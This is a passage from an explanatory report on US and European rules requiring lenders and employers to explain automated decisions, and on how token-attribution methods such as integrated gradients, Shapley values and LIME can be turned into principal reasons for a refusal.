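Business groups disliked the approach. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected to the October version, which presumed influence when the reviewed output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer can independently reach the same conclusion as the software. His logic is fair, but the employer controls the evidence about how its reviewer worked, and a rejected applicant has almost no way of getting it, so there is a good case for making the employer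 produce it. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pressed for stronger rules.

Crenshaw also opposed a provision in the October draft that treated a tool's final score, rank or inference as personal data, which the company would have to hand over on request. He warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. Applicants could not have demanded a correction of the score, because both the draft and the act limit corrections to factual data. If the software recorded four months in a job instead of four years, an applicant could have that error corrected, but she would need a human review to challenge the low rating that resulted.

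A rejected applicant can request such a review where it is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review. An employer that plans to show its reviewer a CV colour-coded by attribution scores should check whether that counts as assistance.

### Lenders in Colorado

Lenders that already send federal notices get some relief. The act exempts certain entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. Under the August draft, a lender would not have had to send a separate Colorado disclosure if it sent an ECOA adverse action notice within 30 days of the decision and added the state's information about the tool and the applicant's rights. The reasons in the notice would still have had to meet Regulation B's tests.

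The draft treated employers' FCRA notices the same way. In its example, an employer uses a tool that draws on consumer reports to pick 10 of 87 candidates for interview. The employer sends the other 77 the federal notice with the additional Colorado information and owes them nothing more. Because the federal notice for employment contains no reasons, those 77 would have learned less about their rejections than people rejected by an employer whose tool read only their CVs.

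Colorado's act covers some decisions for which lenders send no federal notice. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that the adopted rules cover loan servicing and debt collection. The August draft gave the example of a bank that sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections because a system inferred from her location, credit score and payment history that she was unlikely to repay. A lender with a sound process for refusals may lack one for decisions like this.

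### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days' warning and a chance to fix the problem if it can be fixed. The obvious way to fix an inaccurate notice is to correct it, which requires the company to find out the true reason for its decision. The act also requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records that show they complied. An employer that relies on attribution would be wise to include the exact input, the instruction to the model and the model's version in those records.

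The status of the lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less clear. KPA, a workplace compliance firm, reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026 blocking enforcement of the 2024 act, after xAI sued and the US Department of Justice filed its own complaint. KPA thinks the litigation lost its practical effect when the new act replaced the 2024 act. But Staney wrote on 3 December that a court order was still blocking enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. He also wrote that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

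These accounts are hard to reconcile. An order against enforcing the 2024 act might not protect a company that violates the act that replaced it. Even if enforcement is on hold, the start date has not moved, and an employer that waits for the ruling could have as little as two weeks to prepare. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general promised in the letter accompanying the October draft to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complained that such a promise is not binding.

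### California and Illinois

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They cover far fewer systems than Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a system only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A system does not meet that test if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Because of its careful hiring manager, the employer in Colorado's example would fall outside the California rules.

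The business must also be fairly large, for instance with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, or deal heavily in personal data. Many lending decisions are also likely to be exempt, because California's privacy law excludes personal data that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs, including much of what banks hold on borrowers.

A rejected applicant covered by the rules can ask for an explanation. The business must then tell her the system's purpose, how it processed her information to produce its output, what the output was and how the business used it. This includes the "parameters" behind the output. It makes more sense to read that word as the features of her application that determined the result. Engineers use it for the billions of weights inside a language model, but a list of those would be useless to her. Attribution could help identify the features, although the rules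 do not require a ranked list of principal reasons.

Before using the system, the business must also tell people which categories of personal information affect the output and whether the output is the only factor in the decision. It must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, except when a hiring system assesses only a candidate's ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not unlawfully discriminate.

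A separate set of California rules has applied since 1 October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they clarify that the state's existing employment discrimination law covers automated systems, including those that only help a human decide. The rules strengthen the position of an applicant who suspects discrimination, but do not entitle her to an explanation.

Illinois requires less explanation than either. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The same amendment forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected classes. Employers can meet the duty to inform with a general notice that AI is in use, without examining any individual result. An older Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews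 requires slightly more. Before the interview, the employer must explain how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it evaluates. Every candidate can receive the same explanation because it describes the system.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies the same rules to lenders and employers. Article 15(1)(h) gives a person the right, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about her. The right mainly covers decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Examples in the regulation's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

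In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed most of the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave when one firm computes a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had computed a score for a person whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

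The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not computed. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose language model rates job candidates, if employers draw strongly on its ratings.

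US law divides these duties less consistently. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* are trying to hold the vendor responsible as a reporting agency, while Colorado requires the employer to inform the applicant and the developer to give the employer documentation.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, established what an explanation must contain, after *SCHUFA* had settled who owes one. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the personal data to reach that result.

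Like Regulation B, the European test requires an explanation of how the decision was "actually" made. Neither a general account of how credit models work nor a plausible story about the individual case meets it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The judges ruled that handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step of the process in detail is not enough. A table of several hundred token scores would probably fail for the same reason, even if every score were correct.

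The court suggested that an explanation might be good enough if it told the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It resembles perturbation attribution, which also changes the input, but the two can give quite different answers.

In the invented loan application, the "4" in "Employed 4 months" had the largest attribution, but deleting it lowered the decision score only to 0.47, which is still above zero, so the model would still have refused the loan. The lender might be right to tell the applicant that her short employment was the most influential fact, but it would have no basis for telling her that she would otherwise have got the loan. Deleting the number also leaves a blank, which is not a variation in her personal data. To find out what longer employment would have done, the lender would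 have to replace "4 months" with, say, "4 years" and run the model again.

The court did not make this form of explanation compulsory or set a test for accuracy. It did rule that a company that objects to disclosure to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that a country may not decide the question in advance like that. A vendor may therefore keep its model's weights from the applicant, but it must be ready to show a regulator how the system reached her result.

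### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a company bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess individuals' creditworthiness.

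A recruiter's involvement therefore does not remove the right. However, Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision, not of the model's output. If a recruiter weighed an AI rating of 40 out of 100 against a strong interview, an employer might claim that listing those two elements explains the decision. But "your rating was low" is hardly a meaningful explanation, and a court could well require the employer to explain the rating too. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right for fully automated decisions.

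Article 86 is due to apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit. The proposal covered the provisions that define which systems are high-risk but did not mention Article 86. If the definition is postponed, a company could argue that the right covers no systems until those provisions apply. It is safer for an employer or lender to assume that the right already exists, particularly since the GDPR may require a similar explanation anyway.

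### The tests compared

The table includes Regulation B for comparison. Only some of these laws require an explanation of the individual result, which attribution could help provide.

| Law | When the duty arises | What the person receives | Test the explanation must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | A lender refuses credit | Principal reasons | Specific, accurate and complete |
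| US discrimination law | An applicant sues with enough initial evidence | A legitimate reason, in court | Clear and reasonably specific; the applicant may prove it false |
| FCRA (US employment) | An employer rejects someone partly because of a consumer report | The report, its supplier's name and a summary of rights | None, because the employer need not give reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A tool materially influences an adverse decision | A description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days | Plain language; the August draft added specific, accurate principal reasons, with inferences and scores |
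| California privacy regulations | A system substantially replaces human judgment, and the person asks | The system's purpose, its output, and how it processed and used her data | Covers how the system produced her own result; no ranking of reasons |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | An employer uses AI in hiring and similar decisions | Notice that it uses AI | None for the individual result |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A decision is solely automated, or another company draws strongly on an automated score, and the person asks | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Concise and intelligible; a formula alone fails |
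| AI Act Article 86 | A company bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |

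## How do gradient and perturbation methods score tokens?

The reasons a lender or employer draws from attribution can depend on the method it picks. For the same loan refusal, two standard methods can put all the weight on the size of the loan, while others put most of it on a late payment and a short time in the job.

An invented lender makes this easy to check by hand. Its model considers three facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if not: a recent late payment (a), short employment (b) and a large loan (c). The decision score is

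s = −2 + 4 × min(1, a + b) + 0.5 × c

and the lender refuses whenever s is above 0. The term min(1, a + b) is the smaller of 1 and a + b. It equals 1 if the applicant has a late payment or short employment, and having both does not raise it further.

| Facts present | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | Approve |
| Large loan only | −1.5 | Approve |
| Late payment, short employment, or both | 2 | Refuse |
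| The same, plus a large loan | 2.5 | Refuse |

The applicant has all three facts against her, so her score is 2.5. The baseline applicant has none of them and scores −2. The example treats each fact as a single input, although a fact in a real application usually spans several tokens.

### Gradient times input

A token enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the decision score changes as one of these numbers changes and everything else stays the same.

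To compute the attribution, software runs the model forward to get the decision score. It then runs one backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training, which produces the gradients for all the tokens at once. Finally, it multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

score of token i = Σₖ eᵢₖ × ∂s/∂eᵢₖ

Here eᵢₖ is the kth number in the embedding of token i, ∂s/∂eᵢₖ is its gradient, and Σₖ adds over every k. *ABLE* (2026) applies this formula to the log-probability of each option in multiple-choice questions. A lender could do the same for "deny" and "approve" and subtract one set of scores from the other.

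The method takes very little compute. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related gradient method took 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a single graphics card. The paper's scores use the length of the gradient, which is never negative, so they can't show whether a fact pushed towards refusal or approval, as a lender needs to know.

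For the invented applicant, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1. Lowering a from 1 to 0.99 leaves min(1, a + b) at 1, so the gradient for the late payment is zero. The gradient for short employment is zero for the same reason. Only the large loan has a nonzero gradient, 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by its input, which is 1 in all three cases, gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.5.

Researchers call this problem saturation. These facts have already raised the score as far as they can, so tiny changes to them have no effect. SmoothGrad, a variant that averages the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the input, makes the attribution scores less erratic, but it would not help here unless the noise were large enough to bring a + b below 1.

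### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a remedy for saturation that is still in wide use. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the actual input, their method measures it all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

score of token i = Σₖ (eᵢₖ − e′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢₖ dα

In this formula, e stands for the embeddings of the actual text and e′ for those of the baseline. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text, and the integral is the average gradient along that path. Software approximates it by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan estimated that each explanation would take 20 to 300 gradient calls.

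All three facts rise together from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline to the invented applicant. The gradient for the late payment is 4 in the first half of the path, where a + b is below 1, and 0 in the second half, so its average is 2. The average for short employment is likewise 2. The gradient for the large loan is 0.5 throughout. The scores are therefore 2, 2 and 0.5.

The token scores add up to 4.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 2.5 and the baseline's −2. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, apart from small errors from using a limited number of points. A lender can use it to check the arithmetic, because if the token scores don't add up, the software used too few points.

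Completeness does not help the lender choose a baseline, though. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone whose only weakness is short employment. That person's score is already 2, so integrated gradients assigns the remaining 0.5 entirely to the loan, and the scores are again 0, 0 and 0.5. A lender with many applicants in new jobs could get a similar result by using a typical applicant as its baseline.

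Text adds another difficulty because it has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models, which generate text one token after another, never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that paper has a natural baseline because it learned to fill in masked tokens, but most chatbots lack one. The points along the path are also odd, because an embedding halfway between a blank and "late" does not correspond to any word.

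The extra gradient calls may not improve the scores much either. In Liu and colleagues' deletion tests on six small models, gradient times input did at least as well as integrated gradients in nine of twelve comparisons. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes scores that add up to the change in the model's output, using only two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes run the model on the original text and on a version in which end-of-text markers replace the tokens under study. For each operation inside the model, the method divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input, and uses this ratio instead of the gradient. In the example of the invented lender, a + b goes from 0 to 2 while min(1, a + b) goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio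 is one half. Multiplying by 4 gives a score of 2 for each of the two facts, as with integrated gradients.

DeltaTrace's speed comes with a drawback. Its scores can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out in older methods of this type. An applicant could fairly ask why that arrangement should affect the reasons she is given. DeltaTrace splits the effect of a multiplication equally between the two things multiplied. When three inputs x, y and z all rise from 0 to 1, z gets half the credit if the network computes (x × y) × z, but only a quarter if it computes x × (y × z), which always has the same value.

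### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest perturbation method and the one that scored the "4" in "Employed 4 months" at +0.63. For a full application x, the formula is:

score of token i = s(x) − s(x without token i)

Deleting one token at a time from a 600-token application takes 601 runs, including one on the full text. Deleting whole sentences instead reduces this to a few dozen. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) applied the method to six models using only their prediction interfaces.

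Removing either the invented applicant's late payment or her short employment leaves her score at 2.5, because the other still keeps min(1, a + b) at 1. A smaller loan lowers the score to 2. Leave-one-out therefore gives 0 for the late payment, 0 for the short employment and 0.5 for the loan size, the same as gradient times input.

Both methods single out the loan, although she would have been refused even with a smaller one. Either of the other two facts is enough for a refusal, so changing only one of them has no effect. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, but nobody concludes from this that fire played no part in its destruction.

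A notice based on these scores would give the loan amount as the only reason. It would omit both facts that could lead to refusal on their own, so the applicant might apply for a smaller loan and be refused again. Such a notice can hardly count as a complete list of principal reasons under Regulation B.

Real files often contain this kind of overlap. The same missed payment may appear in a credit report, on a bank statement and in the applicant's own letter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines the problem in long documents, where masking a fact can leave the answer unchanged because the fact is repeated elsewhere. It studies a benchmark whose builders picked evidence by masking parts of a page and measuring how much less likely the answer became. The benchmark kept 68% of the annotated questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated.

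Some researchers think repeated information should score low. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that credits each part of the input only with what the rest does not already supply, and proves that two exact copies of a statement both score zero. This is useful for deciding what to cut from an overlong prompt, but wrong for a lender, because a late payment that appears twice in the file could be left out of the reasons given for a decision.

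A zero score is also easy to misread. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to judge whether a model relied on a passage or on knowledge from its training. If a passage has a low share of the total score, the method concludes that the model relied on its training instead. Under that rule, the invented applicant's late payment would count as unused.

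### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint profit fairly among the people who produced it. Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in 2017 in a method called SHAP, which divides the change in the decision score among the facts in the same way.

Start from the baseline and add the facts one at a time, in some order, noting how much each raises the score when it arrives. Then do the same for every other possible order. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution:

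| Order of arrival | Late payment | Short employment | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, c, b | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c, a, b | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Whichever of the two sufficient facts comes first gets all 4 points, and averaging splits them. The general formula groups together the orders that give the same comparison:

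score of input i = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and s(S) is the decision score when only those inputs are present. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

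Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values for language models also give equal scores to inputs that make the same contribution in every combination, and zero to an input that never changes the result.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, as *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the method to financial text, acknowledges. Every input can be present or absent, so the exact calculation needs 2ⁿ model runs for n inputs. Three facts need 8 runs, 20 need about a million and 30 need over a billion. Software therefore tries a random sample of orders, using about n runs for each. In the example, a single order would give the late payment a score of either 4 or 0, both far from the true value of 2. With 100 random orders, the score has a standard error of 0.2.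 For an application divided into 30 facts, 100 orders would take about 3,000 runs.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but they don't always. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the entire output to the first number, because it is smaller all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two numbers. The researchers call the preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

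### Linear surrogates

Another way to save runs is to test many altered versions of the application and fit a simple formula, the surrogate, to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Make copies of the text with random tokens deleted. Describe copy j by a list zⱼ that has a 1 for each token still present and a 0 for each deleted one.
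2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(zⱼ), which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Find the intercept w₀ and the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ π(zⱼ) × (s(zⱼ) − w₀ − w · zⱼ)²

The product w · zⱼ adds the weights of the tokens present in copy j to give the surrogate's prediction for that copy. The sum over all copies measures how far these predictions are from the model's actual scores. The fitted weights are the attribution scores.

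With all eight versions of the invented applicant weighted equally, the best linear surrogate is −1 + 2a + 2b + 0.5c. Its weights match the Shapley values, but its predictions are off by 1 in every case. For the applicant, it predicts a score of 3.5, while the actual score is 2.5. No linear formula can fit these eight cases better, because the second sufficient fact adds nothing once the first is present.

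If the lender instead gives almost all the weight to the original and the versions with one fact missing, the fitted scores return to 0, 0 and 0.5. The setting that defines resemblance in LIME therefore affects which facts score highest. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists this setting among several known causes of unstable LIME explanations.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the approach to text that language models generate. They usually delete whole sentences, choosing at random with every combination equally likely, and measure the probability p of the original response each time. Their surrogate predicts ln(p / (1 − p)). If "deny" and "approve" were the only possible answers, this would be identical to the decision score. The fitting minimises

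Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − w · vⱼ)² + λ × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where vⱼ records which sentences version j contains, yⱼ is the measured value for that version, b is now the intercept rather than short employment, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty, a technique called LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one of their examples, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens.

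The saving is possible only when few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few did in summarising and question answering, but a refusal could rest on a dozen small weaknesses spread across the file. In that case 32 runs would probably be too few, and the penalty might erase factors that contributed to the refusal.

A surrogate can also include combinations. For facts that are either present or absent, the invented lender's formula is the same as

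s = −2 + 4a + 4b − 4ab + 0.5c

The term −4ab shows that the two sufficient facts overlap completely, which none of the single scores showed. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for such terms by running the model on randomly masked inputs, fitting decision trees to the results and extracting the important combinations from the trees. An earlier method needed about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and *ProxySPEX* needs roughly a tenth as many.

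### What the methods need and what they give

| Method | Access | Model runs | Late payment, short employment, large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 of each | 2, 2, 0.5 |
| DeltaTrace | Weights | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2, 2, 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | Decision score | n + 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | Decision score | 2ⁿ | 2, 2, 0.5 |
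| Sampled Shapley values | Decision score | About n per random order | Close to 2, 2, 0.5 |
| Linear surrogate, all versions weighted equally | Decision score | The user's choice; 8 here | 2, 2, 0.5 |

Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 suit a notice of refusal much better, since they rank the two sufficient facts highest. But the applicant still can't tell from them what would have changed the outcome. A different lender with the formula −2 + 2a + 2b + 0.5c would also give her a score of 2.5, with the same Shapley values. Clearing the late payment would lower her score to 0.5 with that lender but wouldn't change it with the original one.

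### Renting a closed model

A lender that rents a closed model cannot compute the model's gradients, so it has to use perturbation. It could compute gradients on a similar open model, but they would explain that model and not the one used to refuse the applicant.

Even perturbation needs the decision score, which is computed from log-probabilities that providers do not always supply. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying they "are not supported with reasoning models". A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, on Google's forum, quotes a similar message for two Gemini models that had returned log-probabilities until then. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are users'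 reports about particular models, so a lender should test the model it plans to rent and find out whether the provider could remove the feature without warning.

Without log-probabilities, the lender can estimate the decision score by running the same application repeatedly and counting the answers, but this requires many calls. If the model answers "deny" three times as often as "approve", the score is about 1.10, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes around 530 answers. Leave-one-out on 20 facts would need roughly 11,000 calls for one applicant. If the model answers "deny" every time, the lender can't get a usable score from the counts and learns only that the score is high.

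### Deleting words from text

All the perturbation methods run the model on unnatural text. For example, deleting the "4" from "Employed 4 months" leaves "Employed months". Mihaila and colleagues point out that a model trained on natural text is unreliable on such fragments, so part of the measured effect may come from the broken grammar rather than the missing fact. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small changes to words or embeddings can cause the same problem.

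Deleting the whole sentence leaves more natural text, but the model may treat an application that doesn't mention work as one from somebody without a job. Removing "Employed 4 months" would then make refusal more likely, so leave-one-out would score the applicant's short employment as a point in her favour. That score is right relative to unemployment, but the lender wanted a comparison with a long and steady job.

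Researchers have tried several alternatives to deleting tokens. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) mostly substitutes underscores, so that the input still shows that something is hidden there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ReAgent that swaps in plausible alternative words. LIME-LLM uses a second language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. It makes 20 versions of each input, half meant to keep the original classification and half meant to reverse it.

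Fluent replacements keep the text grammatical, but each replacement states a new fact. Changing "Employed 4 months" to "Employed 4 weeks" will probably give a score with the opposite sign from changing it to "Employed 4 years". In LIME-LLM, another model chooses the replacement. A lender would do better to choose the comparison itself, write it down and use the same one for every applicant. Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 short texts, such as film reviews and hateful posts, which have little in common with a loan file.

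### Words that work together

Take an application that contains the phrase "No late payments", and suppose the model produces these decision scores:

| Text | Decision score | Leave-one-out score of the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | −0.5 | |
| late payments | 0.9 | "No": −1.4 |
| No payments | 1.3 | "late": −1.8 |
| No late | −0.3 | "payments": −0.2 |
| (whole phrase deleted) | 0.0 | Phrase: −0.5 |

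The word "late" in "No late payments" gets the strongest score in favour of approval. The score is a correct measurement, because removing "late" leaves "No payments", which would look terrible. But nobody could put that score in a notice. The three words' scores add up to −3.4, while the phrase as a whole scores only −0.5. Testing the phrase as a unit avoids the problem, provided someone knows in advance which words belong together.

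That is easy with a short negation and much harder when the words are far apart. "The account was in arrears" on page one might no longer matter if page three says "the bank has since confirmed its error". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) illustrates how large joint effects can get. It planted pairs of invented words in the training data of a system that classifies requests, so that the two words together decided the category. Either word alone typically moved the log-odds by 2.4, but the joint effect was about 17. LIME and SHAP don't score such an effect separately, so they have to spread it over the individual words.

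### When the model reasons first

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an applicant's file affects the decision both directly and through the intermediate tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of influence. Suppose a model writes, "She has missed two payments recently and has only just started her job, so the risk is high", and then "deny". If the lender deletes the missed payments from the application but leaves this reasoning in place, the decision score will hardly change, because the reasoning still mentions them.

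In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how attribution changes as a model's reasoning grows longer. They tested Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on tasks in which they knew which input tokens held the answer. With longer reasoning, the reasoning's share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the proportion of these key tokens that ranked in the top tenth of input tokens by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%. Integrated gradients can also be slow, taking more than 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens by their account.

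Pan and colleagues' own method, FlashTrace, works backward in stages, attributing the answer to the reasoning, then the important parts of the reasoning to earlier text, and so on until it reaches the input. It is over 130 times faster than the methods they compared it with. But its scores cannot be negative, so they don't separate facts that counted against an applicant from facts that helped her. Pan and colleagues stress that the scores measure how much of a token's information carries over into the answer, not its direct causal effect.

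Liang and colleagues keep the signs of the scores and usually explain the reasoning and the answer together, by measuring how much less likely the whole response becomes when parts of the input are masked. This is the wrong quantity for a lender explaining a refusal. If the reasoning mentions in passing that the loan is for a car repair, masking "car repair" makes that sentence much less likely, so the words score highly even if they had no influence on the refusal. DeltaTrace can also explain the final word alone, but it then holds the reasoning fixed, so facts copied into the reasoning can still affect the answer after they are masked in the input.

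Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead map the links between steps. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the input and the response into units such as sentences, removes them one at a time and records how the log-probability of every later unit changes. A linear formula fitted to the results gives a weight for each pair of units:

log-probability of unit t = constant + Σ (weight of earlier unit u on t) × (1 if u is present, 0 if not)

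The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units, so an application of 20 sentences followed by 60 sentences of reasoning needs about 80 runs, plus one for the original. AttriCoT needs log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, including the old reasoning, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

The map might show that "deny" depended heavily on a sentence about job stability, and that this sentence depended on "Employed 4 months". That is closer to a reason than a list of scores for the reasoning alone. But the links can also lead to a sentence that states no fact about the applicant. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that the most influential sentences in a chain of reasoning typically plan the next step or backtrack. A sentence like "Let me focus on employment first" may have influenced the whole decision, but a lender could not give it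 as a reason for refusal.

The most direct way to capture both routes is to change the fact in the application and have the model generate its reasoning again. Because the reasoning varies between runs, the lender has to repeat this many times with and without the change and compare how often the model refuses. Testing 10 facts, with 100 runs for each changed version and 100 for the original, requires 1,100 complete chains of reasoning for one applicant. This is slow, but it doesn't require weights or log-probabilities, and it works even when the provider hides the reasoning.

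## How can token scores be turned into principal reasons?

To turn token scores into a letter of refusal, the lender groups the tokens into factors, chooses a baseline, ranks the factors, shortens the list and puts the remaining factors into words. Each of these five steps can change the reasons an applicant receives, even if every token score is correct.

### Grouping tokens into factors

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant largely because of her job. Her file mentions a recent start date, a probation period, a temporary contract and a gap before this job, which together take up eight tokens. The other facts against her take up one to three tokens each. In this invented file, all the scores push towards refusal:

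| Factor | Tokens | Highest token score | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Overdue card debt | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Size of the loan | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rented home | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the lender ranks factors by their highest token score and gives the top four as reasons, it leaves out her employment, which had the largest total effect. Ranking by average score also leaves it out. Ranking by total score puts employment first and leaves out the rented home instead.

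Even then, the result depends on what the lender treats as one factor. Each of the four facts about her job has a total of 0.24. If the lender treats them as separate factors, none makes the list, because the rented home is fourth with 0.25. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample notices, has one box for "length of employment" and another for "temporary or irregular employment". If the lender puts two of the facts under each heading, the two headings score 0.48 each and come second and third. If the lender instead treats all four job facts as one factor but merges the card debt and the inquiries into "credit history", credit history scores 1.05 and comes first.

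Under the appendix, a lender that considers bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should treat them separately. If it ignores finance-company references altogether, its notice should say "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". This guidance works for a scorecard, which lists its factors. A language model has no such list, so the lender has to define the factors itself. It should do so before it sees any scores, and the factors should be specific enough for a notice.

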